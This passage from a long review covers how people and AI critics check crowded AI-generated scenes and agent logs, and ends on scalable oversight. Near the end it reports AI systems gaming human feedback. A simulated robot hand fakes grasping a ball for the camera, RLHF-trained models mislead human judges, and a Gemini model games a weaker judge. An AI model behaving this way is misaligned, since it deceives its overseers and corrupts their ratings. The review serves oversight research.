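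| Generated cook | Real left cook | Real middle cook | Real right cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.55 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| Middle | +0.45 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The diagonal shows how much of their own appearance each cook has lost. Tian and colleagues set the limit for appearance at about −0.37, so the left and middle cooks fail and the right cook passes. Off the diagonal, a value of about 0.11 or more means someone has come to look like the wrong person. Here the left cook matches the real middle cook and vice versa, which is a swap.

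Other errors leave different patterns. In blending, one generated person matches two or more real people. In dominance, everyone in the generated image matches the same real person. In drift, a generated person matches none of the real people. Because the software pairs people by position, two cooks who trade places also produce a swap, but it appears in both the face and appearance matrices, while an apron swap appears only in the appearance matrix.

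The matrices showed errors that whole-image scores did not. Seedream 4.5 ranked second of six generators on one common measure of similarity to the original photograph (0.85, against 0.87 for the best), but 54% of its images blended faces. Appearance swaps occurred in 23% of the images from Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and 2.5% of those from GPT-Image-1.5.

People labelled 3,664 pairs to test the method. In 1,132 they judged whether a generated person was consistent with their own original, and in the other 2,532 whether the person had been confused with someone else. Each judgment concerned a single dimension. The next table reports agreement with these labels as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair labelled yes gets a higher score than one labelled no. Chance is .50 and a perfect ranking is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, answered the same questions for comparison.

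| Dimension | Own original: matrix | Own original: Gemini | Someone else: matrix | Someone else: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | .87 | .78 | .85 | .69 |
| Appearance | .93 | .81 | .90 | .76 |
| Pose | .76 | .65 | .71 | .59 |
| Expression | .80 | .84 | .74 | .67 |

The matrix matched human judgments more closely than Gemini did on every question except whether a person had kept the right expression. It matched them more closely than GPT-5.2 did on every question. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better.

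These results suggest that software could take over many narrow comparisons, especially of clothes. They don't show that people find more swaps by judging pairs than by looking at the whole image, because the labels cover only pairs. The scenes are also small. A scene with four people needs 16 comparisons per dimension and one with eight needs 64, which is easy for software but tedious for a rater.

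The same idea might work for the kitchen video. A program could compare the cooks before and after the third one walks past, and the apron swap would appear as two large values off the diagonal. This would work only if the program followed each cook correctly through the gap.

### A checklist for video

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, evaluate videos made from several reference pictures. Part of their method is a checklist on binding, which means whether each feature, object and action belongs to the right person. It has six questions:

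- Does each person keep the same identity throughout?
- Is it possible to tell the people apart?
- Is each person wearing the right clothes?
- Does each person have the right accessories and props?
- Does the right person perform each action?
- Do interactions involve the right people in the right roles, such as A giving something to B?

Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model, answers each question with a yes (5 points), a partial yes (3) or a no (1). Questions that don't apply to the prompt aren't scored, but a required relation missing from the video counts as partial. Five yeses and one no average 4.3 out of 5, so a video with a complete apron swap can still get a high score.

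The checklist divides the judgment by type of error, but each question still covers everyone in the scene. To reduce the number of people a rater has to follow, the project would have to ask about each cook separately.

A model can misread even a narrow question. When asked whether someone adjusted the position of a plant, the model first answered no for videos in which a person picked the plant up and moved it elsewhere, apparently because it interpreted "adjusted" as a small movement. When asked whether a scene was backstage at a theatre, it answered yes for a scene on the main stage. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which the model compares its answers to the same question across all the generators and corrects inconsistencies.

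Four people also compared videos made from the same inputs. The generators' benchmark win rates for consistency with the references correlated at .94 with their win rates among people. Because this correlation compares overall results for at most eight generators, it is weak evidence that the checklist catches the same individual swaps that people do.

### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

Eight entities need 36 checks, one for each entity and one for each pair. If each check has an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, instead of the 2% assumed earlier, and one alarm is enough to reject the scene, the share of clean scenes rejected is

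1 − 0.95³⁶ = 84%.

With twelve entities there are 78 checks, and the share of clean scenes rejected rises to 98%. Raters would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per question to reject only 10% of clean scenes with eight entities. Few raters are likely to be that accurate when two similar-looking cooks walk past each other.

A different rule for combining the answers can help. The table is based on the assumptions that raters catch an error 80% of the time when asked about it, that each flawed scene has one error covered by one question, and that all answers are independent.

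| Rule for rejecting a scene | Clean scenes rejected | Flawed scenes rejected | Answers needed for a clean scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question raises an alarm | 84% | 97% | 36 |
| At least two questions raise an alarm | 54% | 77% | 36 |
| A second rater confirms an alarm | 9% | 67% | About 38 |
| Two of three raters raise an alarm on the same question | 23% | 92% | 108 |

Asking a second rater to confirm each alarm adds little work, because a clean scene produces only 1.8 alarms on average. However, this rule misses a third of the flawed scenes. Asking three raters every question catches more of them, but if each answer takes one viewing of the six-second clip, the 108 answers take almost 11 minutes. These figures also depend on raters making mistakes independently. If an awkward camera angle misleads everyone, a second rater will confirm the first one's mistake.

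Another option is to score a scene by the share of questions it passes. *NegT2IBench* gives each image both this score and a stricter label that requires every element to be right. The share is poor at detecting rare errors in large scenes. With the rates above, a clean scene passes an average of 95% of the 36 questions and a scene with one error passes an average of 93%, a difference too small to tell most individual scenes apart. Kasaei and colleagues found a similar problem in automatic question-based scores, which often bunch near the maximum.

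Weights can make serious errors count for more. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, give points for each requirement an image meets, subtract penalties for errors the prompt never mentioned, such as fused limbs, and divide the result by the points available. One image of a car-shaped mailbox could earn up to 54 points. It lost 10 because the mailbox didn't look like a car and 17 in penalties, so it scored 27/54, or 50%.

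That example also shows that separate answers can conflict. The AI judge marked the address on the mailbox's sign as exactly correct, which was worth 10 points, but then deducted 6 for garbled, incomplete or illegible characters on the same sign. The method's rules prohibit scoring one fact twice, but its formula simply adds up the answers. A project could instead have contradictory answers rechecked.

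Agreement with human labels is a poor way to choose between rules when most outputs are good. In *CodingVBench* (2026), a judge that accepted every video would match 318 of 359 human labels, or 89%, without detecting any failures. A judge can also raise its agreement just by rejecting fewer videos. Hit rates and false-alarm rates for whole scenes give a better comparison.

### What dividing the sky gains and costs

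Air traffic control divides a visual task among people by sector, with a handover whenever an aircraft crosses from one sector to the next. In *A Method Framework for Automatic Airspace Reconfiguration*, Ye, Kong and colleagues (2019) model the work as monitoring, which takes time in proportion to how long aircraft spend in the sector, and coordination, which takes a fixed time per handover.

Moving a sector boundary mainly redistributes the monitoring work. The total hardly changes, because the aircraft still spend as long in the air. More boundaries mean more handovers, so the best plan balances the work across sectors while minimizing crossings.

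Ye and colleagues applied the model to four sectors around Taiyuan in northern China. With the existing boundaries, the busiest sector had 4,025 seconds of work per hour, above their limit of 3,420. Three computer-generated plans reduced this to between 2,890 and 3,316 seconds. They also cut the total from 12,577 seconds to between 10,191 and 10,655, a reduction of 15 to 19%. In this model, that reduction must come almost entirely from fewer handovers. Smoothing the jagged new boundaries then added some work back. The model counts only seconds of work, not mistakes that controllers make at handovers.

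The benefit of splitting an airspace sector also depends on the direction of the cut. A US Federal Aviation Administration rule limits the number of aircraft in a sector at once to about 5/3 of the average number of minutes each spends there. If a crossing takes 12 minutes, the limit is 20 aircraft, or about 100 an hour. If the sector is cut across the route, each half takes six minutes to cross and can hold 10 aircraft, so still only 100 an hour can pass. If it is cut between two parallel routes, each new sector can handle 100 an hour, for a total of 200.

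This suggests dividing a video among raters by person rather than by time. If one rater watches the first three seconds and another the last three, every cook appears in both parts. If two cooks' aprons swap at the cut, neither rater can notice unless the first has noted who was wearing what, and those notes help only with details the first rater thought to record.

Dividing by person also leaves gaps, because no rater is assigned pairs that are split between groups. If two raters each watch four of the eight cooks, they cover 12 of the 28 pairs and leave 16 unchecked. With four raters watching two cooks each, 24 pairs go unchecked. A rater could still catch an apron swap between groups by noticing that one cook's apron has changed. But if a cook in one group hands a plate to a cook in another, no rater is responsible for checking that the plate leaves one hand as it reaches the next. Overlapping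 groups, like those in the six-viewing plan, solve this but take more viewing time.

### Errors that fall between the questions

Yes-or-no questions about pairs won't reliably find an error that arises only when three entities combine, such as the nightly backup failing because of the three changes together. Adding a question for every group of three would raise the total for eight entities from 36 to 92. With a 5% false-alarm rate per question and the strictest rule, raters would then reject 99% of clean scenes.

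Sometimes raters can measure each entity separately, with a single judgment still covering the whole scene. In the clip of three steel balls, raters could measure the speed of each ball and a program could compare the totals before and after the impact. This works only if the raters measure accurately enough and someone knows the rule in advance, so it won't catch an unfamiliar kind of three-way error.

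A list can also omit the error. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque show an image in which DALL-E 3 put everything in the right place and wrote the requested text, but gave a person an extra arm. A list based only on the prompt would miss this, because no prompt would ask for two arms. They added a separate check for missing or extra parts, incomplete objects and impossible arrangements such as floating objects. On their most demanding prompts, the generator that performed best overall failed this check in 32% of cases.

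The check for incomplete or impossible things is itself a small whole-scene judgment, so it still requires looking everywhere. Abdoli and colleagues try to narrow it by showing the image to the AI model that writes the questions. The model goes through seven common kinds of failure, such as duplicated subjects and impossible shadows, and writes a specific question for each one that could apply. These questions may be better than ones written from the prompt alone, but if the model misses a subtle swap, it may never write the question that would reveal it.

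### Whether people judge better in parts

There is little direct evidence on people. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) compared whole and split descriptions of real photographs. In the whole version, people chose between a full caption and a copy with one object, attribute or relation changed. In the split version, they chose between two short statements about that detail alone, such as "there is a sofa" and "there is a chair". Three annotators judged a random 1% of the material.

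Accuracy was about 94% in both versions, so splitting did not visibly improve it. Agreement was higher for the short statements, with a Krippendorff's α (a measure similar to κ) of .86 against .77, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. If each annotator is right 94% of the time and the correct choice is equally often first and second, independent mistakes would produce an α of about .77. A higher α with the same accuracy means that the annotators shared more of their mistakes, or that the answer key had more errors that they all noticed.

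The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit, since accuracy on whole captions was already 94%. The two captions differed in only one detail, so anyone who compared them knew what to check in the photograph. A rater looking for an error among eight cooks doesn't know which detail to check.

*VisExMEM* collected both kinds of judgment from the same people. On 30 shared images, raters agreed moderately on the overall match, with a mean κ of .60. But comparing how much raters agree on each kind of judgment wouldn't show which kind is more accurate.

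Splitting has no clear advantage for machine judges either. Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve automatic measures with human scores for 2,400 images. On complex prompts, VQAScore, which asks only whether the image shows the whole caption, had a correlation of .64 with human scores. TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, which split the caption into several questions, had correlations of .52 and .41. But TIFA did better than VQAScore on counting (.53 against .47), and the Scene Graph did better than VQAScore on arrangements in depth (.43 against .34). The measures also use different models, and the images came from much older generators, so the results don't isolate the effect of splitting.

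The seeded-error test described earlier could isolate the effect of splitting on human judges. One group would judge whole scenes, and another would answer separate questions about the same scenes. Both groups would have the same total viewing time, because otherwise the second might find more errors just because answering 36 questions makes people look for longer.

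## Directing the rater's attention

An attention aid directs the rater to part of the scene without splitting the judgment into smaller ones. In the kitchen video, a program could draw a coloured trail behind each cook, put a red box around two aprons, or show two stills of the same cook, from before and after the third cook walks past. The trail is a display change, which makes something easier to see without implying that anything is wrong. The box is a pointer, which marks where the program predicts an error. The stills are evidence, which the rater can use to check that prediction.

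### Changing the display

An ordinary radar screen shows each aircraft's altitude as a small number, which controllers can read only by looking directly at it. They can see colour, size and shading in their peripheral vision, which may be why colour-coding the altitudes helped controllers in the experiments by Remington and colleagues.

Palmer, Clausner and Kellman (2008), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*, measured how much a similar aid helps with different numbers of aircraft. They drew higher aircraft larger and darker but kept the printed altitudes, so the size and shading added no new information. Forty students looked at still displays of 2, 7 or 12 aircraft and reported whether any two would collide. Students who saw both cues did about as well with 12 aircraft as students with the ordinary display did with 7, and about as well with 7 as the latter did with 2.

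In a second experiment, 60 people saw 12 aircraft in every display. Size and shading together raised accuracy from 68.5% to 78.5% and shortened the average response by more than two seconds. Half of the displays contained a conflict, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The aid raised the margin over guessing by about half, from 18.5 to 28.5 points, but people still misjudged more than one display in five.

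Altitude is a good feature to highlight because aircraft at different altitudes can't collide. Kitchen scenes have no close equivalent. A program could tint cooks who share a counter the same colour to help a rater find the pairs most likely to interact, but a swap can also involve two cooks at different counters.

Flashing attracts attention more strongly than colour does. In *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1990), 64 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Their main task was to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. They also had to press a button whenever a small triangle, representing an unidentified light aircraft, appeared among green dots of similar size. Each student saw one kind of triangle. The times below count a miss as 90 seconds. The miss rates are for students who had less time to spot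 conflicts in the main task.

| Triangle | Average time to notice it | Missed under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Green, steady | 18.0 seconds | 14% |
| Red, steady | 10.4 seconds | 5% |
| Green, flashing | 5.3 seconds | 0% |
| Red, flashing | 3.2 seconds | 0% |

Steady triangles took longer to notice near the edge of the screen and under time pressure, but flashing ones did not. Flashing could therefore help people notice errors at the edge of a scene, which they tend to miss when they are busy with something in the middle. Thackray and Touchstone warn that flashing can also distract, and recommend letting controllers switch it off by touching the target. In their experiment, only real targets and the main task's alarm flashed. A program that made part of a video flash would first have to suspect an error there, so it could flash a part that has no error.

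Even a display that is always right can mislead people who misread it. In *Augmented Visual Feedback* (Eisma, Borst and colleagues, 2020), twenty-four engineering students had ten seconds per still scene to judge whether two aircraft would collide. Some of the students saw a diagram on one aircraft, with a red zone and a line showing the aircraft's speed and direction. If the tip of the line was in the red zone, the two aircraft would collide. The diagram raised the detection rate from 79.1% to 93.4% and made the task feel much easier, but the false alarm rate hardly changed (14.6% with the diagram, 17.5% without).

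Some students seem to have misunderstood the diagram. In six of the safe scenes, the line crossed the red zone but ended outside it. These scenes drew the most false alarms, each from 27% or 36% of the students who had the diagram. Students with the diagram also spent 57% of their viewing time on the aircraft that carried it, compared with 29% for students without it. They spent half as much time as the other group on the second aircraft. This did no harm with two aircraft and a correct diagram, but in a scene with eight cooks, a graphic on one cook could take attention from the other seven.

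Slow motion should help when raters lose track of people because they move too fast. Alvarez and Franconeri's measurements imply that the top speed at which a person can follow eight objects is about a quarter of the top speed for four. Playing the kitchen clip at quarter speed might therefore let a rater follow all eight cooks, and each viewing would take 24 seconds. But slow motion doesn't spread the cooks out, and the third cook would block the view for four times as long. The experts in *Physion-Eval* had slow-motion playback, but they also had training, so their results don't isolate the effect of slow motion.

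A trail would save the rater from remembering where each cook had been, but its value depends on how the program recognises people. If the program identifies them by clothing, it will attach the blue-aproned cook's trail to whoever wears the blue apron after the swap. The two trails will then cross behind the third cook, and the error will look like two cooks changing places.

### When the pointer is wrong

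A wrong highlight doesn't always do harm. *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance* (Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues, 1991) reports how long people took to search realistic Space Shuttle displays. On the existing, poorly laid-out screens, highlighting the right item sped up the search, and highlighting the wrong one did not slow it down. On screens with a better layout, highlighting had no reliable effect. Tidying a cluttered log might therefore remove much of the need for highlights.

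Someone searching for a known item can usually tell at once when the wrong item is highlighted, and knows to keep looking. But a rater searching for any error doesn't know whether there is another to find. Mammogram reading is closer to the rater's task, and wrong marks increase misses there.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to find abnormal masses in mammograms. In each of three experiments, 40 people saw images in which a red box sometimes marked a suspicious area. Of the images with a mass, 60% had the box around it, 20% had the box somewhere else, and 20% had no box. In the first experiment, people missed the fewest masses when the box was around the mass and the most when it was somewhere else. A box on an image without a mass also led to more false alarms. When the box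 was in the wrong place, people who noticed a cancer outside it were more likely to call it benign.

Kunar and Watson also describe earlier experiments in which, when a mark was wrong or absent, people missed more cancers than those who never had marks. This is over-reliance, or trusting an aid so much that its mistakes make a person's judgment worse than it would be without the aid.

Warnings can reduce over-reliance, but a mild statement that the boxes could cause people to miss cancers had no measurable effect. In the second experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, while the other half read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms, but benefited just as much from correct boxes. Every participant read one of the two messages,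 so part of the difference may come from the encouragement to use the boxes. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

In another experiment by Kunar, people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before the boxes appeared than when the boxes were there from the start. A rater could likewise watch the kitchen clip once without marks before seeing what the software flagged. Patterson and Kunar (2024) also point out in *The message matters* that boxes drawn over breast tissue can hide what is underneath. In the clip, a box around two aprons leaves the aprons visible but may cover a hand at its edge.

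*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that experienced readers' decisions to call women back for further tests were also strongly associated with the software's marks, both for healthy women and for those with cancer. The marks may not have caused those decisions, because suspicious-looking tissue could have led to both the mark and the decision. The software marked 64% of all cases, which included 315 cancers and 861 normal films. Even if it marked every cancer, it must also have marked about half of the normal films.

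### Whether a pointer helps on balance

A pointer is worth using if the extra errors people find where it points outnumber the extra ones they miss elsewhere. Suppose a rater finds a share u of errors without help, a larger share m of those that the pointer marks, and a smaller share v of those that it doesn't. If the pointer marks a share h of all errors, the change in the hit rate is

hm + (1 − h)v − u.

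The pointer leaves the rater's hit rate unchanged when the share of errors it marks is h = (u − v)/(m − v), where u is the unaided hit rate and m and v are the hit rates on marked and unmarked errors. For example, a rater might find 50% of errors without the pointer and, with it, 85% of marked errors and 35% of unmarked ones. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the mammogram experiments. If the pointer marks 60% of errors, the hit rate rises to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35% = 65%, a gain of 15 points. If it marks 30%, the hit rate stays at 50%.

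The average can hide a loss on one kind of error. In the next table, four-fifths of all errors are entity errors, such as malformed hands, which the pointer is good at finding, but it is poor at finding mistimed collisions.

| Kind of error | Share the pointer marks | Found without the pointer | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity errors | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Interaction errors | 10% | 50% | 40% |
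| All errors | 58% | 50% | 64% |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would adopt the pointer, and its raters would miss more interaction errors than before. Their ratings would also penalize the generator less for those errors.

An evaluation of the pointer must also count the clean clips it wrongly marks. Suppose the pointer marks a quarter of all clean clips, and the rater flags 25% of those and 10% of the unmarked ones. The false-alarm rate then rises from 10% to about 14%. Sensitivity (d′) still improves from 1.3 to 1.5 over all errors, but it falls to 0.8 for interaction errors. A test with seeded errors could reveal this drop if it includes errors the pointer leaves unmarked.

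### How good machine critics are

A pointer for AI-made scenes has to come from a machine critic, usually a general AI model that can view images or video. Chinchure and colleagues built *SPOTLIGHT* partly to test such critics. Each model had to list the errors in the videos and when they occurred, and the researchers compared its list with the 1,604 errors that human raters had recorded in the same way.

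| | Errors matched by description | Errors matched by time | Errors matched by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 34% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 44% | 13% |

The model came close to a person on description and on timing separately, but matched only half as many errors when both had to be right. It often described a real error but put it at the wrong moment, or marked the right moment but described something else. A rater following such a pointer could end up at the wrong second of the clip with a plausible description of what to look for.

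When Chinchure and colleagues split the task among several copies of a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, the share of errors matched by both description and time rose from 8% to 13%, about the same as for Gemini. Giving the model the video in two-second pieces raised the share only to 10%. Short pieces show more detail but remove the context that a critic needs to find many continuity errors.

Models did badly at spotting the physical errors in *Physion-Eval*. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the visibly flawed third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones. The best of the ten model critics they tested had a hit rate 19 points above its false-alarm rate on third-person clips and 10 points above it on first-person clips. The critics did worse on first-person clips, whereas the untrained viewers did better, with differences of at least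 48 points on those clips and at least 25 on third-person ones. More frames per second and longer reasoning hardly helped the critics.

The critics' explanations could be wrong too. In one clip, the experts saw water spray from a piece of ice for no reason, and then saw the ice grow as it melted. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a problem with a shadow that wasn't there.

Models have since done much better on a simpler task. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on the same set of portraits. The best of the 14 models released in June or earlier scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties (88.5%). Four weeks later, the researchers tested five new releases, and one of them, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8%.

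Another of the July releases, claude-fable-5, recognised all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. Its sensitivity was the highest of any model (a d′ of 3.4, compared with about 2.4 for young adults), but it answered "AI" on too little evidence. This bias matters when a model is used to point raters to rare errors. If ten of 1,000 portraits were AI-made, a model with these rates would flag all ten and about 225 real ones, so 96% of its flags would be wrong. Over six runs with different labelled examples, the average model also gave conflicting answers on a quarter of the images, partly because of random variation between runs. For claude-fable-5 the share was 11%.

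The portrait and video results are compatible. A portrait shows one person at one moment, and the model only has to answer "real" or "AI", without finding an error. The video critics were older models and had to follow events over time. Current models are probably better at this than Gemini 3.0 Pro was, but a high score on portraits doesn't show that a model can find an apron swap among eight cooks.

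Machine critics are also less accurate on longer agent logs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to name the earliest step that had made a run fail. The models were right 42 to 53% of the time on logs that averaged 29 steps, but only 7 to 17% of the time on coding logs that averaged 120 steps. These logs differed in task as well as length, but accuracy also fell with length when the researchers grouped logs from two other test sets by number of steps. Even the weakest model did better than a random guess among 120 steps, which would be right less than 1% of the time, but it was not accurate enough for a rater to rely on.

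The failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined closely contained an average of 7.6 errors each, and agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't decisive. A critic can therefore point to a real error that doesn't matter. The researchers' system discards a suspected error unless it can quote both the mistaken step and what that step contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier result. It found the decisive step in 24% of the coding logs. The two quotations would also give a human rater something specific to check.

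### Evidence without a verdict

A rater who sees a critic's conclusion may accept it without checking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a DeepMind researcher explains that to detect this, researchers have to separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, because an aid can raise average accuracy while making raters less accurate when the AI is wrong.

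*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) used this method to compare nine kinds of help with no help. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and each group of raters saw different parts of its work. The comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and right only about 60% of the time. The table shows how some kinds of help changed raters' accuracy.

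| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and chosen quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No reliable change (61.5% and 64.0%) |
| Verdict only | Rose | No reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
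| Two opposing arguments | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only the quotations raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. The full report with its verdict gave the largest gain when the AI was right, but losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled that gain overall. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a 15-point rise in the correct cases adds 9 points overall, and a fall of about 22 points in the other cases removes them. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same rise and fall would leave a gain of 11 points. Showing a verdict may therefore make sense when the critic is reliable, even though it does more harm each time the critic is wrong.

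For a video, the equivalent of a quotation might be the pair of stills of one cook, without a caption claiming a swap, so that the rater no longer has to remember the first apron. However, Jain and colleagues tested only text, and the stills would work only if the program had matched the right cook in both. A collision would need a short clip instead, because stills don't show timing well.

### Giving people the cases that AI finds hard

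Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the sentences between people and AI. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human raters' majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people did better, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%.

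Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that people take over multiplied by their advantage on them:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points.

When raters had quotations to help them, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

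With practice, raters working alone improved from 75.1% accuracy on the full set in the first round to 82.7% in the final round. By then, quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the hard sentences, and the full report with verdict and confidence made raters significantly worse. Dividing the sentences still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. An aid that helps new raters may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

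This division works only if the AI's confidence is low where it tends to be wrong. A critic that confidently passes an apron swap will never send the clip to a person. In *Physion-Eval*, the critics mostly judged flawed clips to be realistic, but the comparison with people doesn't show how confident they were.

### Showing people what an agent did

Agent logs can contain all the evidence a rater needs and still be too long to use. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent uses a web browser while a person supervises. They ran three studies with twelve people each.

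In the first study, people used the ordinary display, which lists every step and adds summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical problem, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of savings on aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

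The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. People found the most errors with a summary of what the task required, fewer with a display that linked claims to their sources, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process.

The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In the third study, people found errors faster with it than with the ordinary display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). People who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new interface (0.85). These figures are imprecise because the study had only twelve participants, but they are a reason not to judge an interface by its users' speed or confidence.

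People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Summaries of the process encouraged this reasoning, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step. A flowchart of the run with mismatched file permissions would have shown one sub-agent writing the function and another writing its tests, as they should have. To reveal the error, the display would have needed to show the integer the function returned beside the text the tests expected.

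## What the limits mean for scalable oversight

Developers train models on ratings, so an error that raters miss in one clip can affect many clips the models generate later. The harm depends on whether raters miss errors at random or keep missing the same kind.

Training can work despite a lot of random error. Networks have learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one. Errors that all lean in the same direction don't cancel out this way.

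### How missed errors shape a model

Suppose 40% of a generator's kitchen clips are clean, 30% contain a malformed hand and 30% contain an apron swap. Two groups of raters each approve every clean clip and half of the flawed ones. One group misses errors at random, so it approves half of each kind. The other misses 10% of the hands and 90% of the swaps. Developers retrain the generator to produce the same mix as the approved clips, then repeat the process.

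| Rounds of training | Random misses: clean clips | Random misses: clips with a swap | Mostly swaps missed: clean clips | Mostly swaps missed: clips with a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 57% | 39% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 69% | 31% |

Both groups of raters start with a hit rate of 50%, and after one round both generators make the same share of clean clips. After five rounds, the first generator rarely makes an error, while the second swaps aprons slightly more often than at the start. Nearly all of the second generator's remaining errors are swaps, so its raters' hit rate has fallen to 10%.

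A missed error can even raise the reward if it comes with something raters like. Suppose raters give a livelier, more crowded video one extra point and take off three points when they notice a swap. If they notice half of the swaps, a crowded video with a swap loses half a point on average, and training discourages it. If they notice one in ten, such a video gains 0.7 points.

An early example involved only a robot hand and a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. It took about 900 choices to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated robot trained to grasp the ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the person saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell the difference.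 Closer attention would not have helped much, because the view lacked the necessary information. The researchers added thick white lines to the display so that people could judge depth.

Later work showed that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. To help them, a language model gave its own answer and argued for it. Training the model on a reward learned from human judgments hardly changed how often it was right, but people accepted its wrong answers 65% of the time after training, up from 41% before.

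The same researchers gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. A pilot study had found that people usually tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. After this training, the students' rate of false approvals rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, and its programs were harder to read. The reward imitated raters instead of using their ratings, but it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

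Those were small models, but the problem also appears with stronger ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer were correct. The researchers could detect this only because they had the right answers, which the training did not use.

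None of these experiments varied the number of entities. If their results carry over to video, training should remove six-fingered hands from crowded scenes sooner than it removes instant apron swaps between cooks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI can make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. People have no habit of checking for apron swaps, for example, because real cooks never exchange aprons in an instant.

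### Recursive decomposition

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In recursive decomposition, a person or an AI splits a question into smaller ones and keeps splitting them until a person can answer each one. These answers are then combined, level by level, to answer the original question.

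This eases the limit on how many things a rater can consider at once. Suppose 64 agents have worked on one program. Raters could compare the agents' work in groups of four, summarise each group, then repeat the process with the summaries until one is left. That takes 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 judgments, none involving more than four items.

But in the first 16 judgments, raters compare only 96 of the 2,016 pairs of agents in detail. For the other 95%, they see only summaries. If agents in different groups clash as the two sub-agents did over file permissions, a rater higher up will notice only if both summaries mention the format.

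Bowkis and colleagues identify two more problems with splitting up the question of whether a new AI system is safe. Experts may still disagree on some of the smaller questions, although splitting helps if each is easier than the original. The answers are also hard to combine when they share a source of error. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their flaws are independent, but 20% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

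Checking the studies in pairs may not reveal this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of findings can be connected even when no two of them are, much as the three changes to the nightly backup caused a failure that no two would have caused.

### Debate

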